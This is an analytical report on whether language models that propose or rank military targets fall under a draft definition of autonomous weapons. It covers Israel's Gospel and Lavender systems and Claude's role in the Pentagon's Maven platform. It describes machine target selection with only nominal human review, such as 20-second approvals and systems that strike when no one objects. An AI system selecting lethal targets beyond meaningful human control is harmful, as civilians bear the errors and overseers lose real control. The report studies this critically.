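*Is the model operating together with a weapon?* According to Sari's survey of national manuals, armed forces define a weapon as something meant to kill, injure or damage. A weapon system also includes the parts that the weapon directly needs, such as sensors, launchers and control equipment. Those parts can perform the autonomous functions, so a language model in a data centre could select targets for a missile hundreds of kilometres away. A permanent data link between the two would clearly count as operating together. It is much more doubtful whether a document that the model drafts and a clerk forwards to a planning cell would count, and the adopted wording sets no minimum level of connection.

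*What is the whole combination capable of?* The capability test includes whether the combination can work without an operator's intervention. One simple check is to imagine that everyone leaves the room once the system is running. If the system still strikes the workshop, the combination can identify, select and engage a target without a person.

A system fits the characterization if people set only a category of target, but not if the attacking personnel determine the specific target.

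Whether a person intervened is a separate question from whether a person determined the target. A technician who restarts a frozen server during an attack intervenes without determining anything, and a planner can determine a target on Monday but play no part when the missile is launched on Tuesday.

### Results for the six set-ups

The entries in the table are an analysis of the adopted wording and the Chair's understandings, not rulings by any state or court.

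| Set-up | Operating together with a weapon? | Capable of all three functions alone? | Who determined the target? | Did a person intervene? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, summary | Hardly: the output goes to a reader | No | The officer, beforehand | Yes, throughout | Outside: people chose the target and attack it |
| B, checked proposal | Loosely, through staff | No | Analyst and commander, from the evidence | Yes | Outside: people settled on this building |
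| C, quick approval | Loosely, through staff and aircrew | No: the attack needs a crew | Doubtful: the model chose and the officer agreed | Yes, by a click and then a flight | Probably outside, mainly because people still carry out the attack |
| D, direct link | Yes | Yes, if a setting can remove the click | Doubtful, as in C | Yes, but only by a click | Uncertain: depends on the click and on the setting |
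| E, veto | Yes | Yes: silence is enough | The model, within a category | Only if someone objects | Inside: a chance to object is not a determination |
| F, no human action | Yes | Yes | The model, within a category | No | Inside |

A summary that leaves out an analyst's "possibly" may still affect whether the attack goes ahead. But paragraph 25 does not count influence as determining the target, and an officer who had already chosen the workshop has determined the target under any reading of the paragraph.

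An analyst who checks the model's proposal can discover that the workshop repairs buses, but has no way to notice a better target two streets away that the model left out. Confirming one building without comparing it with others is probably enough for the exclusion, which requires people to determine the specific target and does not mention alternatives.

A state that fielded the veto system might argue that a supervisor who watches the countdown and stays silent has decided to attack. This is hard to defend under the capability test, because the attack would also happen if the supervisor were absent. The officer has also set only a category, which does not take a system outside the text. If the supervisor actively confirms one building during the countdown, the classification for that attack becomes as uncertain as it is in D.

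F already has a real counterpart. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that hit a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years ago and killed at least two soldiers. AI identified the targets inside an area that people had selected. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

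Choosing a target from the objects in a field is much simpler than working out from intelligence reports that a building is used to repair missiles. Sari thinks it unrealistic, for now, for a deployed weapon to perform the whole targeting process, partly because it would need nearly as much computing power on board as an intelligence centre has. This matters less if the computers stay at headquarters and only the warhead flies, and the words "operating together" cover that arrangement. But Sari adds that headquarters have not automated the whole process either, so the version of F in which a language model builds its own target files remains hypothetical.

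### Why a quick approval is hard to classify

In both C and D, a person must act before anything explodes. That act probably counts as human intervention under the opening sentence, which sets no minimum for time or information. Sari quotes a 2025 American paper under which an autonomous system can "initiate and execute" every action needed to engage a target. In D the officer initiates the attack and the machines execute it, so D is not autonomous on that view.

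It is less clear who determined the target. The officer asked for a category, missile-repair sites in one district, and the model determined which buildings belonged to it. If the weapons had been launched at that point, the set-up would be E or F. The only difference is that someone then agreed with the model, and the wording does not settle whether agreeing with a determination amounts to making one. The Chair's phrase "have themselves determined", from the United Nations transcript, referred to groups of targets, so it is suggestive but not conclusive for a single building.

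There are respectable arguments that the click is enough. A minister who signs a decision that officials drafted has made the decision, even without reading the annexes. The exclusion mentions personnel "deciding upon" the attack. The British military manual, which Sari cites, makes people responsible for precautions whenever they have any discretion in how an attack is carried out, and an officer who is free to refuse has some discretion.

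But Sari points out that selecting something ordinarily involves alternatives, criteria for telling them apart, and a decision to prefer some over others. In C, the model found the alternatives and applied the criteria. The officer saw one building and could only say yes or no.

Sari also considers the reverse case, in which people find and identify a target and a machine formally approves it by applying programmed criteria. Sari concludes that the machine is not really choosing, and that the weapon is in effect attacking a target people had preselected. By the same reasoning, an officer who approves a target whenever the model's paragraph mentions two sources is not really choosing either. Sari does not draw this conclusion, and the cases differ somewhat because, unlike a fixed program, an officer can depart from a rule of thumb. Still, it would be odd to ask whether formal approval is a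 real choice when a machine gives it but not when a person does.

Approving targets as a list makes the problem worse. If the model compiles forty addresses and the officer approves them all with one click after a minute, each building gets an average of a second and a half. Each address is specific, but the officer did not put the group together, unlike a reconnaissance officer who identifies an enemy formation.

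C and D raise the same doubt about the click, but with different consequences. In C the attack still needs a mission plan and an aircrew, and NATO doctrine requires someone to positively identify the target before the weapon is released. The crew might see buses in the yard. Because the combination cannot attack without these people, C probably falls outside paragraph 25 even if the officer's click determined nothing.

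D has no such second reason. If an administrator can switch off the approval step, the combination is capable of attacking without intervention, and only the approval click keeps it outside the definition. If the launcher cannot physically fire without an operator's key, D lacks that capability and falls outside the definition regardless of what the officer knew. Two systems that behave identically on the day of an attack could be classified differently because of a setting that nobody touched. A supporter of the capability test could reply that this is its purpose, since commanders under pressure do change settings. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognizes targets, shows how easily a system's classification can change. Its operator normally assigns one target to each bomb. Sari reports that the maker leaves it to the user's policy whether the bomb may attack something else if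 it cannot find that target. Sari also reports that the maker has described automatic choice of a second target as a possible future addition.

Most governments would probably place D outside the definition because a person approved each target by its address, though the text could also be read to include it.

### The case for a line at engagement

In Sari's account, every formulation put to the expert group required engagement, and a 2021 Chair's paper stated that systems with autonomy only in other functions cannot be characterized as autonomous weapons. The August 2024 draft, which Sari quotes, slightly qualifies this. It covered systems able to perform all three functions and also those that could "support the accomplishment of these tasks". Read literally, that could have included a language model that drafts target folders. The next version, about ten weeks later, dropped the phrase.

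Advice also applies no force, so people have a chance to catch a mistake before it does any damage. The measures in the expert group's report suit physical weapons. Limits on search time and area make sense for a drone, but they can't be applied to a written summary.

Another argument for drawing the line at engagement is that it keeps a named officer responsible for every approved attack. The June draft stated that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. Calling C autonomous might even weaken the officer's sense of duty by suggesting that the machine made the choice. But answering for an attack afterwards differs from checking it beforehand. An officer who read only one paragraph can be held to account for approving the attack without being able to explain why the workshop was on the list.

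The most practical objection to an earlier line is that it would cover ordinary office software. A database query for buildings with doors wide enough for a missile launcher might reduce several thousand candidates to two hundred, removing far more than the commander does in the final choice among five. If removing candidates were the criterion, the query would qualify, as would a filtered map or a spreadsheet.

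Governments already struggle with the narrower concept. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means while the Pentagon is building AI into its weapons. Investigators can at least usually tell from logs whether a weapon fired without human approval. These arguments are good reasons not to stretch a weapons convention to cover every program that narrows a list. They give less reason to treat C and B alike, and both fall on the same side of the line.

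### The case for an earlier line

People in the autonomous-weapons debate disagree about whether humans should control the weapon, its critical functions or each individual attack. Ekelhof starts from how armed forces exercise control in practice, and argues that control runs through the entire targeting process and that staff should be able to trace every target back to the operation's objectives. Target selection happens at several points in that process, often with no weapon nearby, so Ekelhof proposes discussing "autonomous targeting" instead of autonomous weapons.

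A twenty-second final approval may be perfectly adequate if people spent months building and checking the workshop's file, because they exercised their judgement earlier. But if a model built the file that morning, even ten careful minutes with its summary may not make up for the missing human judgement. A rule based only on the last step cannot distinguish between these cases. Ekelhof later wrote, in a passage that Sari quotes, that compliance with targeting rules is "typically shared or distributed" among many people, so the final approver was never meant to provide all of it.

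Ekelhof argues that new technology might increase human control by giving staff a better picture of the situation, although careless use could cause an unacceptable loss of control. Staff can also lose sight of their purpose without AI. Ekelhof quotes American air force doctrine, which warns that staff absorbed in the daily rhythm of operations can fall into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy". For a treaty drafter, the weakness of this account is that Ekelhof identifies where to look but doesn't specify how much control must exist at each point, or which loss of control should change a system's legal category.

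Delegations that wanted a wide definition warned the expert group that if selection means only the final approval, the definition would not cover a system whose proposals a person merely rubber-stamps. They proposed covering systems that identify *or* select targets, and then engage them. Sari accepts the concern but rejects this wording, because identification and selection are not separate jobs that either people or the machine can take over completely. If people do all the selecting while the machine identifies and engages, people have preselected its targets. They have in effect done the same if they do all the identifying and the machine only applies fixed criteria to their findings.

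Sari therefore proposes a broad meaning of selection that includes identification and all the intermediate choices. The definition would then depend on which of these tasks people perform and which they delegate to the system. The Israeli Harpy, for example, is a munition that circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives on any radar whose signal matches its library of hostile radars. People define the category of target, assemble the library and set the required certainty before launch. The Harpy then detects a particular radar, matches it to the library and attacks.

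The next table extends Sari's method to two of the language-model set-ups. The Harpy column follows Sari's description, and the rest is analysis.

| Task | Harpy | B, checked proposal | C, quick approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the category | People | People | People |
| Finding the individual target | Machine | Model | Model |
| Judging whether the evidence is reliable | Machine, to a level people set | Analyst | Model, if anyone |
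| Deciding that this object fits the category | Machine | Analyst | Model |
| Approving the attack | Machine | Commander | Officer |
| Paragraph 25 | Inside | Outside | Probably outside |

Before the attack is approved, the division of labour in C is much closer to the Harpy's than to B's. The model's task in C is arguably harder than the Harpy's, because a hostile radar can be identified by the signal that defines its category, while the model has to infer a missile-repair workshop's function from trucks, deliveries and intercepted calls, none of which is enough by itself. Sari likewise argues that the reliability of weapons that recognize targets by learned features depends on how well those features track what matters legally.

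Sari still does not want the definition to cover decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon must still be a weapon, and Sari would keep the exclusion for specific targets that people have determined. This leaves a gap in the argument. Sari offers the broad meaning of selection as an answer to nominal approval, since an officer who merely confirms a target has done little of the selecting. But if confirming a specific target also counts as *determining* it, the system is excluded again. Analysing the division of labour can close the gap only if the same analysis is applied to the word "determine", which would require negotiators to decide which tasks a person must perform. Sari mainly advises states to specify which tasks they may delegate and under what conditions, and they could follow that advice equally well in a separate rule on decision support.

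### Whether the approval could have changed the outcome

A third possible answer is that an approval counts as human control only if the person would have rejected a wrong recommendation. This test resolves much of the argument about whether clicking to approve is enough, because it separates a reviewer who can stop a mistaken attack from one who only starts the weapon. A quick review can also pass the test, as when an experienced officer spots a bad file in ten seconds.

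The test needs a slightly more exact form. Let e be the share of the model's recommendations that are wrong. Let c be the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and f the share of correct ones that the reviewer also rejects. Among approved targets, the share that is wrong is then

e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Suppose that one recommendation in ten is wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors and rejects 5 percent of the correct targets reduces the share of errors among approved targets from 10 percent to about 2.3 percent. A reviewer who rejects 5 percent of both wrong and correct targets leaves that share at 10 percent. The second reviewer's rejections may look independent in the records, but they add no information about which targets are wrong. Approval is nominal whenever the share of wrong targets the reviewer rejects (c) equals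 the share of correct targets the reviewer rejects (f).

This is difficult to use as a legal definition. A catch rate describes many decisions, but a lawyer has to classify one system or judge one attack. If the recommendation was correct, the test depends on what the officer would have done with a different file. The same system could also count as autonomous at four in the morning, when the reviewer is exhausted, but not at noon. Paragraph 25 uses capability partly so that states can classify a system before anyone fires it, and a reviewer's alertness isn't one of the system's capabilities.

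Someone would also have to decide which recommendations count as wrong. It may not be clear from the rubble whether the workshop repaired missiles, and a recommendation that was reasonable given the evidence can still turn out to be mistaken. There is also no obvious pass mark. A reviewer who catches half the errors is clearly useful, but few people would be comfortable calling that control over a bombing campaign.

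Armed forces could measure how often reviewers catch errors by mixing known errors into the recommendations, as researchers do in experiments. In live operations they would need a reliable way to stop a missed error from becoming an attack, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. A small sample would give only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 68 to 99 percent. The result might not hold for a new version of the model or in a busier week.

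Other governments would have even less evidence. The files are secret, and a state could train its best reviewers for the test and use others in war. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate insisted that the expert group's report must not be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data. States that guard their software this closely are unlikely to share records of their officers' mistakes.

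A treaty could regulate the conditions that make a useful rejection possible. It could give reviewers the right to see the original footage and the authority to reject a target without justifying themselves to a superior, and it could limit how many targets they handle in an hour. These conditions would distinguish B from C fairly well. An inspector could check them in the software and the duty rosters, but could not confirm that an officer watched the footage with an open mind.

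## Testimony about Israel's target-generation systems in Gaza

Some of the most detailed public accounts of people approving machine-proposed targets come from Israeli officers who served in the war in Gaza, which began after Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. The officers described three programs: Gospel, which proposes buildings; Lavender, which rates people; and Where's Daddy, which alerts staff when a listed person is at home. None of these is a language model, so the accounts offer little evidence of how often a language model would pick the wrong target. They describe how people approved a machine's proposals during a war.

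Nearly all the witnesses are anonymous. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023 with the Hebrew site Local Call, draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. The magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on six intelligence officers. The magazine shared the Lavender accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's coverage is not independent confirmation.

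The Washington Post and the Associated Press also did their own interviews. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024) draws on interviews with more than a dozen people for the Post, and the NZ Herald also ran the article. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) uses the Associated Press's interviews and internal company data. A longer version in the Irish Examiner, *US-made AI empowers Israel’s warfare*, reports interviews with six current and former soldiers. Some officers may have spoken to more than one newsroom, but readers cannot check this.

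### Gospel and the supply of buildings

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, combines hundreds of predictive algorithms. According to the NZ Herald text, it processes intercepted communications, satellite images and social-media data, and outputs the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other possible targets. One former military leader said that it could search years of satellite images in 30 minutes, instead of a week, and find tiny changes that might indicate a buried launcher. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank, a standing list of places to strike. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said that Gospel also recommended the private homes of suspected militants.

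The IDF (2024) describes the same process more modestly in an article on its website, which says that Habsora suggests objects that may deserve an analyst's attention. According to the article, the analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. One former officer told +972 that a person looked at every target but did not need to spend long on it. Another, who had worked in the targeting division, said that staff followed a checklist and that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. The IDF's account and the former officers' accounts could both be accurate, because staff could formally meet the examination requirement by rushing through a checklist.

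The production figures come from named officials. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the system had generated 100 targets a day during the 2021 war, compared with 50 a year from analysts before. In a press release of 2 November 2023, the military said that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. At the 2021 rate, the system would have produced fewer than 3,000 new targets since the war began. Either it had become much faster or "helped" includes targets that were already in the military's bank. Dwoskin reports that the military began with that bank and turned to Gospel when it ran low. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the total bombed had passed 22,000 by mid-December.

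### Lavender and the rating of people

The officers quoted by +972 Magazine said Lavender's developers gave it data on known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and it then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled those members. Three people told the Post that a score could rise if someone shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed phones or addresses, or appeared in Hamas files. An intelligence officer told the Associated Press that family ties counted too. People who scored above a chosen threshold became potential targets.

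One source who had worked with the data team said the training examples included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Training on such examples can raise the score of any civilian whose phone records look like a rescue worker's.

In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. But sources described a scoring system to three newsrooms. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, a commander in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, also described software that detects "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. The commander said that staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and people made the final decisions. The scoring may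 technically take place in a program separate from the database, but the lecture is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial that it uses AI to identify militants. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The reported error rate comes from a check about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender and judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without studying the raw intelligence, according to +972's sources. A sample of 300 would give a margin of error of only about 3.5 percentage points either way, so the main weaknesses are that the result depends on what the checkers counted as affiliation and is valid only for the threshold they tested. B., a senior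 officer, said that staff attacked at a lower threshold on days when they ran out of targets. When they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to return police and civil defence workers, so the true error rate on those days may have been well above 10 percent. The length of the list also changed with the threshold, peaking at 37,000 according to B.

B. reported checking dozens of people a day, spending 20 seconds on each to confirm that the target was a man. Hamas's armed wing has no women, so a woman's voice on the phone meant the software had made a mistake. If the target was male, the attack could go ahead once staff had considered the expected harm to civilians.

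B. claimed to have added no value to the process, a slight exaggeration. The check would catch a militant's phone that now belonged to his wife, but would miss one that he had given to a son or brother, which B. said was the usual mistake. If one in ten people were marked wrongly and a fifth of those errors led to a woman, the check would reduce the share of errors among approved targets from 10 percent to about 8.2 percent.

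The Post's sources describe more varied vetting. Analysts took anywhere from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender, according to the NZ Herald text. Two people said the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration.

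The IDF says its rules require a trained analyst to identify every target and do not allow software to do so. It also says a person's inclusion in Lavender is never enough by itself to identify them as a target.

### Where's Daddy and attacks on homes

Where's Daddy tracks the movements of people on a list, many of whose names come from Lavender. When someone on the list appears to have come home, it alerts a targeting officer, who marks the house for bombing. People therefore act at two points, when they add a name and when they mark a house. One source told +972 Magazine that they had added about 1,200 names without consulting anyone, because the number of attacks had fallen.

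An alert that a target is at home can be out of date by the time a bomb falls. According to +972, officers did not always verify in real time that the target was still there, and on several occasions aircraft destroyed a home when the target was elsewhere.

The Post's investigation supports this only indirectly. One soldier described obtaining real-time photographs of people inside their homes and using facial recognition to match them with images in Lavender. This technique was different but served a similar purpose. In its statement, the IDF rejected "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes" but did not say whether it has software to detect when a target is at home.

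### How well other reports support the figures

| Reported figure | Original witnesses | Support elsewhere | Military's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 37,000 people on Lavender's list | Four officers, to +972 Magazine | Dwoskin reports large lists but not this number | No such kill list exists |
| About 10 percent wrongly marked | Several officers, number not given, to +972 | No second source for the sample | The tools reduce errors, and analysts verify each target |
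| 20 seconds per approval | One officer, B., to +972 | Dwoskin reports three minutes to five hours | An analyst must examine each target independently |
| Sex of the target as the only check | B. and other officers, to +972 | One person told Dwoskin that this happened "at certain times" | Same reply |
| 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | Two officers, one for each number, to +972 | Dwoskin cites Breaking the Silence for about 15 and the New York Times for 20 | Staff assess each strike individually, not by category |

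The best-supported figure is the permitted number of civilian deaths. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organization, based its number on many soldiers' testimonies. The limit changed over time, which may explain why witnesses disagree. B. remembered a limit of 15 in the first week, which was cut to five and later raised. +972's sources said the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for several attacks on senior commanders. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told the Post that the accepted ratio in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant.

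Staff can still assess each house individually under a fixed limit, by counting the likely occupants and comparing the total with the limit. But the proportionality test also requires weighing the military value of each attack, and +972's sources said that nobody did this for individual junior militants.

The estimates were sometimes crude. One soldier's unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Its analysts estimated how many people were in a district from the phones connected to a nearby mast, then divided by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 percent or less, the program showed green and the file could go to a commander. The method did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. A single house could also be crowded even when the district average was low. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined another Israeli tool, which used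 phone-mast data to monitor evacuation, drawing partly on personal data of Gaza residents that the military had published online, apparently by mistake.

### Language models in Israeli intelligence work

Israeli intelligence also uses language models, but reports mostly link them to translation and search. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian from March 2025, describes a large model that Unit 8200 was training on intercepted Arabic conversations. Three Israeli security sources confirmed the model existed, and one said its training data contained 100 billion words.

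Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, explained the project's origins in a public lecture. He said that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had refused to let the unit put its model on an internal offline network, and that the models then available could not handle spoken Arabic dialects. After October 2023, experts from technology companies joined the work as reservists. The model was still being trained in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the unit had started using it. Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*, which summarizes a New York Times report based on accounts from nine Israeli and American officials, mentions an Arabic chatbot that analyzes text messages and social-media posts. This may be the same project.

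Smaller language models were already in use, especially in the West Bank. They sorted, transcribed and translated conversations, so commanders who knew no Arabic could read them and choose people to arrest. Two sources said that the models helped the army find Palestinians who had expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack Israelis. In the West Bank, Israeli intelligence sources worried more about the number of arrests than about accuracy.

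Mednick and colleagues report the clearest link between commercial models and strikes. An intelligence officer told them about using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to search large collections of text for passages such as those where people give each other directions. Staff could then compare the results with the military's own targeting systems to find a location. Company data showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools and of OpenAI models, but did not specify which models. In March 2024, the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology was nearly 200 times what it had been before the week leading up to the 7 October attack. The reporters did not publish the starting level, so the ratio does not show how much the military used the technology or how much of that use involved targeting.

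Translation errors can lead to a mistaken attack even when no software proposes the target. One intelligence officer reported seeing targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. Two former senior military leaders told the Post that an internal audit had found that some language software failed to process important slang correctly. The military says that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target. But listening to the original recording takes an extra step, and Dwoskin reports that senior commanders did not learn whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. A commander without that information would not know which findings most needed a second look.

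OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had no partnership with Israel's military and that its policies forbid using its products to harm people. About a year earlier, it had dropped its ban on military use and begun allowing some national-security work. In September 2025, according to Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, Microsoft ended Unit 8200's access to technology behind a system that collected millions of Palestinian phone calls a day. Microsoft objected to the unit storing surveillance data on Azure, so its decision did not address the use of AI in targeting.

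Less information is available from 2026. Ynet's *Seconds that save lives* quotes Colonel Rotem Bashi on the campaign against Iran, in which headquarters, pilots and naval vessels used one system with the same data. Bashi described shared data and synchronization, which do not require a language model. The IDF article on intelligence technology, updated in October 2026, still discusses Habsora and Lavender and does not mention language models.

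### The software and the rules on civilian harm

Early in the war, commanders decided to make every member of Hamas's armed wing a target regardless of rank, and to allow attacks on those members in their family homes. No program required either decision. According to +972 Magazine, officers had previously built individual cases against a few dozen senior militants, but they could not do this for the tens of thousands of people the new policy covered, so they used Lavender to produce the list.

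B. gave the best evidence of how the rules alone affected attacks. When the limit fell from 15 civilians to five and the software stayed the same, attacks became "really difficult" because staff could not bomb a house while the whole family was there.

The limit on bystander deaths can matter far more than the error rate of the target list, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 strikes each kill the intended person and ten bystanders, and that ten of the intended people are really civilians. The strikes kill 1,010 civilians. A perfect list would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 110 civilians. Keeping the same list but halving the number of bystanders killed per strike would save 500.

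The number of strikes also matters, and software can increase it under any limit. Mimran told the Associated Press that up to 20 people once needed a day or more to review and approve a single airstrike, while the military was now approving hundreds a week. But some of the heaviest bombing had little to do with Lavender. In the first five days of the war, the military struck 2,687 targets and classed 1,329 of them as "power targets", which +972 Magazine says are high-rises and public buildings.

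### How far the testimony goes

The accounts are good evidence that in some units, for some of the war, an officer could approve an attack on a person without examining why the software had marked that person. Several witnesses described their own part in this, and B. defended the statistical method as more trustworthy than a soldier who had just lost a friend. Officers say they had permission to skip a step, and a denial based on written procedures does not refute that.

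The testimony does not establish how common such approvals were. B.'s figure of 20 seconds is an estimate of one person's routine, and the witnesses' timelines are hard to reconcile. Another officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but other sources say that permission to adopt Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war. The period of minimal checks on junior militants was short if both accounts are right, but it could have covered thousands of strikes if E. is wrong. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

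Even insiders may be unable to trace an error. In November 2023, an Israeli strike on a car in southern Lebanon killed three girls and their grandmother. According to the Irish Examiner's version of an Associated Press report, an intelligence officer said that AI had probably pinpointed a residence and that people in the target room would have decided to strike. The officer said the mistake could have happened at any stage. The military denied using AI during the strike but refused to say whether AI had helped select the target.

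It is also unclear whether officers would have made fewer mistakes without the software. The military says its tools reduced civilian casualties. Mimran thinks they improved the pace of targeting but not its quality. Comparing error rates would require files compiled with and without Lavender, at the same stage of the war and under the same limit on civilian deaths. But unaided officers would probably have produced far fewer files, so they might have killed fewer people by mistake even with a higher error rate per target.

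## Reports on language models in American targeting

American forces run a language model inside their targeting software, but the public accounts of it come mainly from company documents, former officials and people who know parts of an unpublished investigation. The Israeli evidence includes officers' descriptions of how they approved a machine's proposals, though that machine was not a language model.

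### From image detection to the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones had recorded far more video than trained analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. An image detector could mark objects of interest for analysts to look at first. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces how the project grew. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, took over soon afterwards and is still the main contractor.

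"Maven" now means the whole program, including the image detectors. The Maven Smart System is the platform staff see on screen. It combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map, and puts a yellow box around each possible target the detectors find. Analysts then confirm or correct the label. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed the platform from 179 data sources in 2024. According to RTÉ, Maven provided targeting information for American airstrikes in Iraq and Syria that year.

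The platform now also handles steps closer to the strike itself. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user clicks on a detected target and compares the distance, fuel and arrival time of the aircraft or other assets that could strike it. The user then orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Combining the systems saves time and probably prevents copying errors, but it may also remove chances for someone outside the targeting cell to look at the target. In the terms of the CCW text, the software and the weapons increasingly operate together, although a crew still has to carry out the order.

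Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000, assuming the number has kept doubling every six months, the growth rate Palantir claims. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

### Where the language model was added

Palantir connects language models to Maven through software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. In November 2024 it announced that it would use this software to bring Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, to classified networks. Few models were available on those networks, and as of CSIS's 2026 account, Claude had powered all of Maven's language functions.

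The Pentagon and Anthropic have since fallen out over the company's limits on military use, and other suppliers have signed agreements for classified work. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* cites a government legal brief saying that the Pentagon is using Grok, a rival model, in Project Maven for operations against Iran. In a news report, "Maven's AI" could therefore refer to an image detector, a program that ranks weapons, Claude or Grok.

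The evidence for what the language model does varies in quality.

| Reported function | Where the claim comes from | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing documents that staff upload, and building custom assistants | Unpublished Palantir documentation, which CSIS reviewed | The tools exist; how much staff use them is unknown |
| Searching the rules on sharing intelligence with allies | The same documentation | The same |
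| Answering questions about the battlefield and proposing courses of action | A Palantir demonstration from 2023 | What the company planned at the time |
| Querying drone detections and recommending next steps | A Palantir blog post from March 2026 | The connection is technically possible |
| Finding patterns over time in thousands of detections | Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief who left government in 2025 | A named insider's account of a capability, not of a particular operation |
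| Scanning and summarizing relevant documents | Semafor's report of March 2026 | A plausible routine use |
| Suggesting and ranking targets | News reports about Maven with Claude inside it | Maven does this; Claude's share is disputed |

The last row matters most for determining where decision support ends and autonomy begins. The Decoder relays a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. It also cites a Guardian report that Palantir's system recommends weapons, taking account of stocks and past performance, and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. Both newspapers attribute these functions to the system as a whole. In a later article, The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That article seems to confuse the number of targets the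 military struck with the number the system suggested, and to credit Claude with all of them.

Other journalists describe a smaller role. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls Claude an add-on and compares it to a sophisticated interface. Its source is Shashank Joshi of The Economist, who says Claude helps synchronize Maven's other modules and models. Defense One also notes that the parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage predate any language model.

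The smaller role probably describes Claude more accurately, but it is still part of target selection. Suppose image detectors have marked 400 lorries, and an analyst asks which of them moved like missile carriers last week. If Claude names six, it has not created a target in the military's sense, but it has removed 394 candidates, which Sari would count as part of selection.

### Figures for staff and speed

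The best-known figure for Maven's productivity predates 2025 and describes an older version of the platform. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in a targeting cell of roughly 20 people. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that this cell could match the one that handled urgent targets during the invasion of Iraq. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history.

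That is a hundredfold reduction in staff, though it compares an exercise with a war, and it measures output rather than accuracy. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence covers speed and staffing and includes no error rates. A cell of 20 also has fewer people who might know that a building had changed hands.

An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced Maven's image models, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image detection. It is unclear what unit the official was using.

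Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that before these tools, staff spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. At that ratio, a target that needed 100 hours of work got 3 hours of analysis. If the work becomes ten times faster, it takes 10 hours, which still leaves room for those 3 hours. If language models then make it another five times faster, it takes 2 hours, so the analysis must have become shorter.

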